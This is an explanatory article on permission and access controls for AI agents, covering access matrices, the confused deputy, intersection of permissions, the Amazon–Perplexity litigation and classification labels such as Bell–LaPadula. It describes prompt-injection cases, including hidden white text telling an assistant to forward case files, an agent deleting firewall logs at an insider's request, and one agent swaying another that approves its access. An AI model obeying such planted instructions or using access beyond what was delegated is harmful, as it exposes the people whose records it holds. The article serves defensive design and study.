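# Permission and access restrictions on AI systems' use of sensitive resources

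## What access means for an AI system

Access restrictions on AI systems are the rules and technical controls that determine which resources an AI system may use and what it may do with them. Many parties set these rules. For example, a government may bar a product from its classified networks, a hospital may refuse to let a model read patient files, and a person installing an assistant on a laptop may choose which folders it can open. Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security, where engineers were already working around 1970 on how to stop one program from damaging another's files. AI agents, which pursue a goal by choosing and using software tools with little human direction at each step, make this problem harder because nobody specifies their steps in advance.

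A resource counts as sensitive when its misuse or disclosure could do serious harm. It may be a device (a staff laptop), data (a payroll database), a network (the internal network that joins a ministry's offices) or physical equipment (a pump in a waterworks). In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many users already give agents much riskier tasks. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents that trade shares and control smart-home devices.

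In a more ordinary case, a clerk at a benefits office uses an AI assistant to read case records, draft a report on them and send it to an outside auditor. This example adapts one from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field.

### From a model to an agent

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, takes in text and produces text. By itself, it cannot open files or send messages. It becomes an agent when a developer surrounds it with software that acts on its output. Pirch and colleagues use the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is an ordinary program with defined inputs, such as one that searches a database or sends an email.

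In the benefits office, the clerk types her request. The surrounding software, which engineers call the runtime, combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools, then passes everything to the model as text. The model outputs a structured line that names a tool and its inputs, in this case a records search for cases closed since July. The runtime reads that line, runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a limit on the number of steps. Only the runtime accesses the database, by carrying out the actions the model proposes.

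To run the search, the runtime needs a network connection to the records server and a credential, which is a password, key or similar secret that the server accepts as proof of identity. Without the credential, the assistant can still write the request for cases closed since July, but the search won't run. Whoever controls the connections and credentials therefore sets an outer limit on what the assistant can do, as long as the software enforcing that limit has no vulnerabilities. That condition can fail. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent runtime released in November 2025, had more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities by the time Pirch and colleagues wrote in May 2026.

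The office is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. It might try a simpler measure, such as a line in the standing instructions that forbids emailing records to outsiders. Pirch and colleagues explain that this is weak because the instruction only influences the model's behaviour, and text that arrives later can change that behaviour.

### The access matrix

Access control is the part of a computer system that determines whether a request goes ahead. In a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) explain that software checks the request against a policy, taking into account the subject (the person or program asking), the object or resource, the requested operation and sometimes circumstances such as the time of day. A permission is a single rule in that policy that allows a specific party to perform a specific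 operation on a specific resource.

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) arranges such rules in a grid called the access matrix. Each row stands for a party, each column for an object that needs protecting, and the cell A<sub>i,j</sub> lists the operations that party i may perform on object j. A small matrix for the benefits office might look like this, where the outside service is a commercial company that analyses text on its own computers.

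| | Case records | Email | Network | Payment system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | read, correct | read, send | connect inside and outside the office | enter a payment |
| Assistant | read | draft; send the approved report to the auditor | connect inside the office | none |
| Outside service | none | none | answer requests from the office | none |

The assistant's row is a grant, which delegates part of the clerk's permissions under stated conditions. One condition is an approval, which means the clerk must explicitly agree before the report goes out. The records have a resource owner, the body responsible for them and entitled to set the terms of their use.

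The assistant's row lists "read" under case records, which does not allow it to pass a record on. To send a record outside the building, it would also need a permission from another column, either to send email or to connect to an outside computer. Zhou and Zhang treat crossing each such boundary as a separate decision, so reading a record, sending it to a hosted service and delivering the finished report each need their own authorisation.

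If an administrator shortened the email cell to "send", the assistant could read a claimant's file, paste it into a message and mail it to anyone. Every individual check would pass, because reading and sending are both allowed. The matrix governs operations on objects but doesn't control what happens to the content once a program has read it. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder used the word confinement for the missing guarantee, under which a program may use the data but the system ensures that it cannot release them.

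### Ability, permission and intention

The assistant's tools, credentials and connections determine what it can do, and the policy determines what it is allowed to do. The clerk's wishes are separate from both, and the policy may not record them.

The office's email tool, for example, probably accepts any address, although the policy allows only the auditor's. Unless a program checks each outgoing message against the policy, the assistant can send messages it isn't permitted to send, and the office is relying on luck to prevent this. In another case, the clerk asks for regional totals, and the assistant opens every claimant's medical notes to produce them. The matrix permits each of those reads, but the clerk didn't want them. The clerk may also want something she has no right to, such as the file of a neighbour whose case belongs to another team.

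A hypothetical scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre shows how easily these get mixed up. A company gives an update agent write access across the file system so that it can install patches. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. It has the ability and the permissions to delete the logs, but the insider has no authority to order the deletion, and the company intended the agent only to install patches. Nothing in the scenario requires unusual technology.

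### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles apply directly to that case. Least privilege means every program and user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, and it also leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. The military need-to-know rule, which secrecy systems apply to people, is one example. The update agent's permissions broke the principle on its first day, because installing patches does not require the power to delete firewall logs.

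Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded from this that the system must reliably identify the source of each request, and that designers should distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier approval. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a modern version of that shortcut, in which the system evaluates a customer-support agent's permissions only once, at start-up. An attacker who later compromises one of the agent's components can use the outdated decision to reach account functions that should have required a new check. For agents, the natural place for a check is after the model proposes an action and before the runtime executes it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) argues for a deterministic check at that point, even where a payment system already has cryptographic proof of consent.

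Checking every request is still not enough if the system checks the wrong party's permissions. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write files in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

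Hardy rejected the obvious fixes. Having the compiler refuse to write to the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and having it refuse the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. He argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and its user, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given write. He proposed using capabilities, unforgeable tickets that each identify a file and authorise its use. The user would have to supply a ticket for the output file, and could supply one for the billing file only if they already had it.

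*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy in terms of the access matrix. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of party and resource. An agent acts as a confused deputy when (user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R, and the agent accesses the resource anyway. In the paper's example, an employee who has no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent has access for administrative work, and it answers. The clerk who wants her neighbour's file is in the same position if the assistant's credential opens every case in the office. A fairly clear fix for this version is for the assistant to use the clerk's permissions whenever it acts for her.

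That cure does much less against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, so that the system follows them. The clerk may hold every permission involved, but the order comes from a stranger. For example, a claimant uploads a letter with a line of white text on a white page, telling any AI system that reads it to forward the other files in the folder. The Record, a cyber security news site, gives a similar example of a CV with hidden text telling the system to approve it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also counts this as a confused deputy: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The formal condition above does not cover the attack when the clerk herself may read and send the files. The broader usage is more helpful, since in both cases a program with wide permissions uses them for somebody who lacks them.

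*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that prompt injection works because language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a form reaches a database as a command, and programmers can prevent this by keeping commands and data apart. A language model receives both as one stream of text. ITPro quotes the agency's view that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the same way. The agency bases this judgement on how the models work and gives no failure rate, but the design of current agents lends it some support. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agent runtimes and found that all four put trusted and untrusted material into one shared context, though the sample is small and they chose a class of agent with unusually wide access. Zhou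 and Zhang describe a partial remedy outside the model, a system called CaMeL that separates planning from data processing and checks policy at each tool call.

The harm an injection can do depends on what the assistant can reach. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats injection as a way around authorisation, in which the assistant uses the user's authority to carry out the attacker's instruction, so severity rises with the authority available at that moment. If the benefits office enforces the matrix as drawn, the assistant may follow the hidden line in the letter and try to email a stranger, but the attempt will fail. The attacker might still distort the report. If the email cell said only "send", the assistant could email the files to the stranger.

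An agent can still use information it reads. Zhou and Zhang distinguish evidence from authority. If an agent already has permission to message an auditor, it may get the auditor's current address from a trusted staff directory. But following an instruction in a document to send a copy to someone else would require a new permission, which the document cannot grant.

### Different routes, different permissions

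Least privilege depends on somebody being able to work out what the job requires. That is feasible for conventional software because programmers fix the sequence of calls in the code. An agent, however, receives a goal and chooses its own steps, often after seeing intermediate results. The clerk's assistant could calculate the totals on the office's own server, or it could pull a larger set of records and send them to the outside service for analysis. Both routes might produce an equally good report, but only the second needs permission to disclose personal data to a company.

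An administrator who looks only at the second route could trim its permissions with great care, find every remaining one indispensable, and still hand over far more than the task needed. Zhou and Zhang therefore move the principle back to the choice of plan. Let Π<sub>q</sub>(g) be the plans that reach goal g at an acceptable quality q, A(π) the permissions that a plan π requires, and G the permissions in the current grant. The agent should look for

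π ∈ Π<sub>q</sub>(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G.

In the benefits office, the assistant's grant allows it to read the records, connect to systems inside the office and send the approved report to the auditor. The local plan requires only these permissions. The hosted plan requires an outside connection, which the grant does not allow. If no adequate plan stays within the grant, the system can request a specific extension, settle for a more modest result or ask the clerk a question.

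The formula does not settle some hard cases. One plan may require reading the more sensitive files locally, while another discloses less sensitive ones to an outsider. No general rule ranks the two, so Zhou and Zhang would show the alternatives with their drawbacks. The assistant may also have to look at some records before it can tell which ones it needs. For this, Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising a limited exploration first and treating any further access as a new request.

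Complete mediation is also harder to achieve. A single call by an agent can trigger actions in other tools, in other agents it has delegated work to, and in services the office does not run. Suppose the office does add the outside service to the assistant's grant, and the service later begins forwarding what it receives to another company. The service's name and inputs stay the same, so each call still passes the office's check, but the records now reach a company that has no row in the matrix.

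## Who has the authority to grant or refuse access

The administrator who filled in the benefits office's access matrix needed someone's authority to do it. If the outside service starts forwarding claimants' records to a second company, someone has to decide whether to add a row for that company. The ministry that owns the records, the clerk, the office, the assistant's developer and the state all have a claim to make that decision.

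### Five claims and their limits

A resource owner's claim to control access rests on property or, for public records, on a legal duty to look after them. Amazon relies on property when it refuses to let shopping agents into its store. Its spokesperson argued that apps offering to buy things for customers should respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. An owner's claim covers only its own resource, so Amazon has no say over what an agent does in another shop. Owning the servers also doesn't settle every question about the data on them, since some of it, such as a customer's order history, is about the customer.

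A user's claim to authority over access rests on consent. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) requires agents to work only under a user's delegation. It models this on contract law, where a delegator hands a duty to a delegate and an obligee is entitled to the result. In the benefits office, the clerk is the delegator, the assistant is the delegate and the auditor is roughly the obligee. The clerk can't grant access she doesn't have, and her consent doesn't replace that of the claimants whose medical notes she reads.

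Consent covers only what the user agreed to, which can be hard to establish. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which users allege that Perplexity's browser kept collecting the addresses of sites they visited after they had switched collection off. If that is true, the browser used access that its users had expressly refused.

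The deployer, in this case the office, has to answer for harm the assistant causes. If the assistant mails case files to a stranger, claimants will blame the office. The office may therefore reasonably set tighter limits than the clerk would choose, but it can't relax the ministry's terms.

The developer's claim to authority over access comes from its contracts and its control of the product. It can refuse to supply a system, attach conditions to its use, or build limits into it. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and Meta declined. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned how far a developer's conditions bind a government customer. But a developer has no rights in the ministry's files, so it cannot grant access to them.

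A state's authority over access comes from its laws. A legislature can forbid access that everyone else has agreed to, and courts decide when ignoring an owner's refusal is an offence. This authority is limited by the state's jurisdiction and the wording of its statutes. If the meaning of a criminal statute is in real doubt, US courts apply the rule of lenity and interpret it in the defendant's favour.

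### The intersection rule

An agent needs agreement from several of these parties at once. Let H be the operations the user holds, D those she has delegated, P those the deployer allows, and O those the owner accepts from an AI system. The agent's effective permission is

E = H ∩ D ∩ P ∩ O.

Law has no separate set because it limits what the other four can contain. For instance, a privacy statute may restrict what the ministry can accept. The developer's conditions are included in P because the office agreed to them when it bought the product.

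Ibrahim and Li build their framework on a similar principle. A request must pass both the checks on the agent and the organisation's existing access rules. Each time one agent delegates to another, the scope must narrow.

Suppose the clerk delegates broad authority to the benefits-office assistant, and the office has set it up to open any case.

| Operation | Clerk holds (H) | Clerk delegated (D) | Office allows (P) | Owner accepts (O) | Assistant may do it (E) |
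|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read her team's case records | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Draft an email | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Connect inside the office | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Send the report to the auditor | yes | once she approves it | yes | yes | once she approves it |
| Read her neighbour's file | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Correct a record | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
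| Enter a payment | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Send records to the outside service | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The first four rows reproduce the assistant's row in the office's matrix. Each of the others fails because of one party.

When access requires every party's permission, adding another party can narrow access but never widen it. The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to rank the parties, but it gives each of them a veto. An owner might refuse access simply to keep out a competitor, and that refusal would still count.

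The system also has to know whether a request comes from an agent or directly from a person, because an owner who can't tell them apart can't apply separate terms to agents. Ibrahim and Li therefore want agents to have their own identities instead of impersonating users.

### When the user consents and the website refuses

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains how the assistant works. It sends screenshots of what the user sees to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. The user's browser carries out those instructions, and only the browser communicates with Amazon.

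Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to add a user-agent string, a label that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and its California counterpart. The CFAA prohibits intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation, and allows both criminal penalties and civil lawsuits. Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly entering private customer accounts and creating security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep AI agents out because they don't look at advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

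In March 2026 a federal district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary ban while the case continues. The court found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reported on 2 April that the ban had been put on hold.

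On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction. It reasoned that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the assistant is a tool. Perplexity's own servers never contacted Amazon's. The court therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed the store, with the assistant's help.

The judges had to distinguish an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. Ropes & Gray note that the earlier decision focused on authorisation and largely assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's servers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an AI browser.

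The Ninth Circuit's ruling on agentic AI accessing Amazon is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the result but quotes the court's disclaimer: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

Amazon petitioned the full Ninth Circuit for a rehearing on 18 August, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court rejected Amazon's latest bid on 10 September and left the August ruling in place. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

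The latest ruling removed part of the amended suit but let the claims over the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, as Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. If the mobile assistant reaches Amazon by a different technical route, the August ruling's reasoning might not protect it.

### Owner-first and user-first arguments

The owner-first argument, put together from Amazon's statements, runs as follows:

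1. Amazon owns the store's computers and may set conditions for using them.
2. A customer's account gives her access under those conditions, which she accepted.
3. The conditions exclude agents that Amazon has not authorised.
4. She can't delegate more access than she holds.
5. So her consent alone doesn't entitle the agent to enter.

The user-first argument starts from the customer:

1. She is entitled to log in, look at products and buy them.
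2. The agent does only what she could do herself, at her direction and through her browser.
3. A person entitled to do something may choose the tool she does it with.
4. So the agent's visit is her visit and needs no separate permission from Amazon.

Both sides agree that the customer may shop, but they disagree about whether permission to use a store includes a free choice of tools. A library would struggle to justify banning reading glasses, but it could reasonably ban a scanner. Comet is like the glasses in that it clicks where the customer would have clicked, but like the scanner in that it sends pictures of her screen to another company. Sending those pictures weakens the second premise of the user-first argument.

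Amazon complains that the agent Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' credentials, and scrapes account data. Meta had already said that Muse uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage and can't see them. If Amazon is right, an owner has security reasons to treat an agent differently from a customer, apart from any wish to protect its advertising.

The owner-first argument is weakest at its third premise, because that premise lets a company write almost any restriction into terms that few people read. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, writes that website operators need the power to repel hostile traffic but will also overclaim any power that courts enforce. People who don't research each site's terms could face legal liability for everyday browsing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction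 Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws.

Amazon's comparison with delivery apps also seems imperfect. A delivery company is normally an independent business dealing with a restaurant, while Comet works inside a session the customer opened.

The owner-first argument still better explains permission inside a logged-in account. Amazon's refusal removes agent shopping from O, and therefore from the intersection. But ignoring that refusal is not necessarily hacking. The Ninth Circuit decided only who "accesses" the store under two statutes, and did not change Amazon's right to set terms. Amazon used that right in September when it blocked Muse and showed users a notice that unauthorised agents violate its Conditions of Use.

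An owner who loses a claim under hacking law can also win one for breach of contract. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that scraping public data was not unauthorised access under the CFAA. A district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, as Ropes & Gray point out.

### When the tool is allowed but the documents are restricted

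Politico reported in January 2026 that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025. He had obtained an exception to use the chatbot, which CISA's parent department blocked for most staff. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only", and the uploads triggered automated security warnings. CISA told Politico that he had permission to use ChatGPT with departmental controls in place, and that his use was short-term and limited.

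This case involves two resources, a chatbot and a set of documents. The exception let Gottumukkala use the chatbot, but it didn't remove the separate restriction on the documents. His seniority presumably entitled him to read the documents, but uploading them also disclosed them to the company that runs the chatbot.

Whether he exceeded his permission depends on the terms of the exception. If it named only the tool, the uploads would be unauthorised under the intersection rule until someone responsible for the documents agreed. An exception that listed both the tool and the permitted kinds of document would have avoided much of the doubt.

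### When an agent can approve access it doesn't have

Suppose the benefits office adds a second assistant that cannot open medical files but can approve others' requests to open them. The first assistant writes a justification for opening a file, the second reads it and approves, and the first gets the file. Checking either assistant's reading rights at the start would have revealed no problem.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, calls the second assistant's power "gatekeeping." He uses "composition" for the related problem that an agent's reach may depend on the actions of other agents it can influence. He proposes supplementing least privilege with "least autonomy," so that designers also limit what agents can bring about through one another.

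His model arranges an organisation's resources in a tree, with departments as branches. The distance between two actions a and b is

d(a, b) = F × 2<sup>−(2D+1)</sup>,

where D is the depth of the lowest branch containing both resources, and F is a sensitivity multiplier between 1 and 2. Actions in distant departments therefore get a higher score than actions in the same team. Two different actions on the same resource have distance zero.

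One agent can influence another if it writes to a place the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. For a shared resource, the model computes the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read, and draws an arrow from the first to the second if that distance reaches a threshold θ. An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows.

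The model flags three patterns:

- In authorisation composition, an agent can approve access for another agent and can also influence it.
- In decision manipulation, an agent can influence the agent that approves its access.
- In cross-domain composition, connected agents together reach areas that policy requires to be kept apart.

Parisel works through an example of an invented company with a threshold θ of 0.21875. One agent writes a market-risk report and puts evidence in a review queue. A second agent reads that queue and can approve releasing a resource to the first. The second agent can also read a deployment policy in the engineering department. The distance between the report and the deployment policy is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875, which just reaches the threshold, so the model flags decision manipulation. Both agents are within their individual limit of 0.5, so checking each separately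 would have missed the problem.

The paper proves that the distance between resources is an ultrametric: for any resources x, y and z, d(x, y) is at most the larger of d(x, z) and d(y, z). It also proves that lowering θ, or adding agents to a flagged group, never removes a warning. These results show that the scoring is consistent, but not that the flagged arrangements are dangerous or that the unflagged ones are safe.

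In the example, a warning can disappear for the wrong reason. If the second agent loses its permission to read the deployment policy, the largest remaining distance is 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.055, which is below θ. The model then removes the arrow and the warning, although the first agent still writes the evidence on which the second bases its approval. For the same reason, the model could miss the two assistants in the benefits office if all their permissions were in one department.

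The method also assumes that someone has correctly mapped the resources, their sensitivity, which approvals open which resources, and which areas must stay separate. The policy owner must also choose θ. The model is static, so it leaves out the order of events, conditional approvals and delays in withdrawing access. Parisel acknowledges these limits and presents the method as a way to find arrangements that deserve review. The paper contains no test on a real organisation, so the method's rates of false alarms and missed cases are unknown.

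The intersection rule can partly solve this problem if the office treats "approve access to medical files" as a separate operation. The clerk could then delegate that power only if she held it, and the office and the ministry would both have to allow an AI system to use it. But the rule applies to one agent at a time, so the office would still need a separate check on who can influence the approver.

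## How secrecy classifications apply to an AI system

The ministry that owns the benefits office's case records can decide one by one which operations it will accept from an AI system. A government with millions of secret documents can't consider every request that way, so officials label each document, and the label determines much of what the owner will accept (the set O in the intersection rule). The US government designed its labels for people who read one document at a time, but an AI assistant can read hundreds in a few minutes, combine them in one answer, and serve users with different clearances.

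### How information becomes classified in the United States

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the US classification rules. Its text is in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). The director of that office, which is part of the National Archives and oversees the classification system, confirmed in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order still defines the rules.

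Information can be classified only if it belongs to the government or is under its control, and falls into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources or weaknesses in infrastructure. An official with the power to classify must then judge that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage, and its expected severity determines the classification level.

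| Level | Expected result of unauthorised disclosure |
|---|---|
| Confidential | damage to national security |
| Secret | serious damage |
| Top secret | exceptionally grave damage |

The order has no scale for telling serious damage from exceptionally grave damage, so the official must judge which applies. An official who has significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and must not classify the information at all if there is significant doubt that it needs classifying. Officials may not use classification to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment.

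Only the president, the vice president, agency heads, other officials the president designates, and people they delegate the power to in writing may make an original classification decision. Holders of this power must take training every year, and those who miss it lose the power until they complete it.

Anyone who extracts or summarises classified material is making a derivative classification decision, which doesn't require original classification authority, and must carry the source's markings over to the new document. If there are several sources, the new document takes the longest classification period among them and lists them all. These rules matter for AI assistants because people often use them to write summaries. Executive Order 13526 requires an identifiable person to be responsible for each derivative marking. When an assistant writes the summary, that person is presumably the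 user who asked for it, and she can mark it correctly only if the system shows her every source it used.

To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance, an official finding that she is trustworthy enough for material up to a given level. She must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that her official work requires that particular document. A top secret clearance therefore doesn't entitle an analyst to browse every top secret file. Agencies often enforce need to know through compartments, which restrict information about a subject or from a source to a list of approved people. An AI system can't sign an agreement or undergo a background investigation, so in practice agencies have to check the computers that run it and the person who uses it.

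### Controlled unclassified information and Impact Levels

A lot of government information is sensitive but not classified. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect, such as personal records or some contracting documents. The government created the category in 2010 to replace inconsistent agency markings, including "for official use only", the marking on the documents that the acting director of CISA uploaded to ChatGPT.

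The Defense Department rates cloud systems by the sensitivity of the data they may hold, using Impact Levels (ILs). IL2 is for public and other low-risk data, IL4 is for controlled unclassified information (CUI), IL5 is for more sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems, and IL6 is for data classified as Secret. The department merged IL1 and IL3 into other levels.

The meaning of "IL7" is less clear. The War Department, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, used the term in May 2026 when it announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Oracle, one of the eight companies, lists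 its government cloud services as covering Impact Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, and names top secret and special access programmes separately. Readers may therefore need to ask which networks a speaker means by "IL7".

An Impact Level describes a computing environment, not who may read a given document inside it. Approving a model for IL6 means that the model may run where secret data is stored, but it doesn't give every user access to all of that data.

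Britain has three classification tiers, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, having dropped "confidential" and "restricted" in 2014. OFFICIAL covers nearly all routine government work, including much that the United States would leave unclassified or mark as CUI. Staff can add the marking SENSITIVE to an OFFICIAL document, but the document stays in the same tier. The British scheme is simpler for staff to apply, but an AI system can infer less about a document's sensitivity from the lowest tier, since a draft press notice and a claimant's medical file could both be OFFICIAL.

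### The Bell–LaPadula model

By the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the research organisation MITRE, produced a mathematical model of the rules such a computer should enforce.

In their model, every document and every running program has a label (ℓ, C). Here ℓ is a level, with unclassified < confidential < secret < top secret, and C is a set of categories, which correspond roughly to compartments. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's:

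(ℓ<sub>1</sub>, C<sub>1</sub>) ≥ (ℓ<sub>2</sub>, C<sub>2</sub>) if and only if ℓ<sub>1</sub> ≥ ℓ<sub>2</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> ⊆ C<sub>1</sub>.

Sometimes neither label dominates the other. For example, (top secret, {Gulf}) has the higher level, but it doesn't dominate (secret, {China}) because it lacks the China category.

Writing L(s) for the label of a program s and L(o) for the label of a document o, the model has two main rules:

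- **No reading up:** s may read o only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- **No writing down:** s may write to o only if L(o) ≥ L(s).

A request must also pass an ordinary access matrix like the one in the benefits office. The labels add limits that users can't waive.

A person with a top secret clearance has promised to keep secrets, but the software she runs can't make that promise. A faulty or malicious program could copy a top secret file into an unclassified folder without her noticing. The ban on writing down to lower classification levels prevents this, and so provides much of the confinement that the access matrix lacks.

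This makes the access-control model well suited to defending against prompt injection. Suppose an assistant has read a secret report and then opens an unclassified email with a hidden instruction to send the report to a stranger. Reading the email is allowed because it has a lower label, but sending the report would be writing down (moving information to a lower classification level), so the system blocks the message even if the language model follows the instruction. A web search from the same session would also be writing down, because the search terms could contain part of the report.

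The model protects only secrecy. Neither rule would stop the hidden instruction from making the assistant distort its summary of the secret report.

### Three documents and two users

Suppose an intelligence agency gives the same assistant to two analysts. Rana is cleared for (top secret, {Gulf}) and Tom for (secret, {Gulf, China}). The assistant can reach three documents:

- a list of ship movements, labelled (secret, {Gulf});
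- an informant's report, labelled (top secret, {Gulf});
- an assessment of missiles, labelled (secret, {China}).

Each analyst's session with the assistant starts at (unclassified, ∅), where ∅ is the empty set. After the assistant reads a document, the system combines the labels by taking the higher level and all the categories from both:

(ℓ<sub>1</sub>, C<sub>1</sub>) ⊔ (ℓ<sub>2</sub>, C<sub>2</sub>) = (max(ℓ<sub>1</sub>, ℓ<sub>2</sub>), C<sub>1</sub> ∪ C<sub>2</sub>).

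Engineers call this rising label a high-water mark. The system refuses any read that would raise the session's label beyond the user's clearance. The last row of the table shows what would happen if both analysts shared a session and the system did not refuse such reads.

| Session | Assistant reads | Session label afterwards | May Rana see the output? | May Tom see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rana's | ship movements | (secret, {Gulf}) | yes | yes |
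| Rana's | then the informant's report | (top secret, {Gulf}) | yes | no |
| Tom's | missile assessment | (secret, {China}) | no | yes |
| Tom's | then ship movements | (secret, {Gulf, China}) | no | yes |
| Shared | all three | (top secret, {Gulf, China}) | no | no |

After Rana's second read, Tom can't see anything new the assistant writes in her session, even a sentence about ship movements that he could have read for himself. The output takes the combined label of everything the session has read, because any sentence the language model writes may depend on either document. A sentence about ships might include a departure time that only the informant knew. Searching the output for copied phrases wouldn't reliably catch this, because the model can paraphrase.

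The shared session is useless if the system enforces the rules, because neither analyst may see its output. If the system doesn't enforce them, Tom might learn about the informant and Rana might learn about the missiles. The agency therefore has to keep the analysts' sessions separate and prevent the assistant from carrying saved memory, stored search results or notes from one to the other.

The drawback is that labels only go up, so by the end of a long day Rana's assistant might mark a lunch booking top secret. Starting a new session for each task helps. A person with the right authority can also review a passage and release it at a lower level. Executive Order 13526 requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified and encourages them to put secrets in a separate addendum where practicable, so that the rest can circulate more widely. An assistant with a single label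 for the whole session can't separate material this way unaided. Newer information-flow systems for agents are meant to track smaller pieces of data, as a later section explains.

### Looking documents up and training on them

*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how companies that supply US agencies keep secrets out of the model. They use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a library of documents and passes the relevant ones to the model along with the user's question. In the article's example, an Iraq analyst asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a secure library set up for her work, gives the results to a commercial model on secure servers, and returns the answer. The library contains no classified documents on China, so she can't get secrets about China by asking. Such systems often delete the questions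 and answers at the end of the session.

This arrangement fits the Bell–LaPadula model quite well. The documents keep their labels and the sessions stay separate. It still depends on staff putting each document in the right library and on the deletion working.

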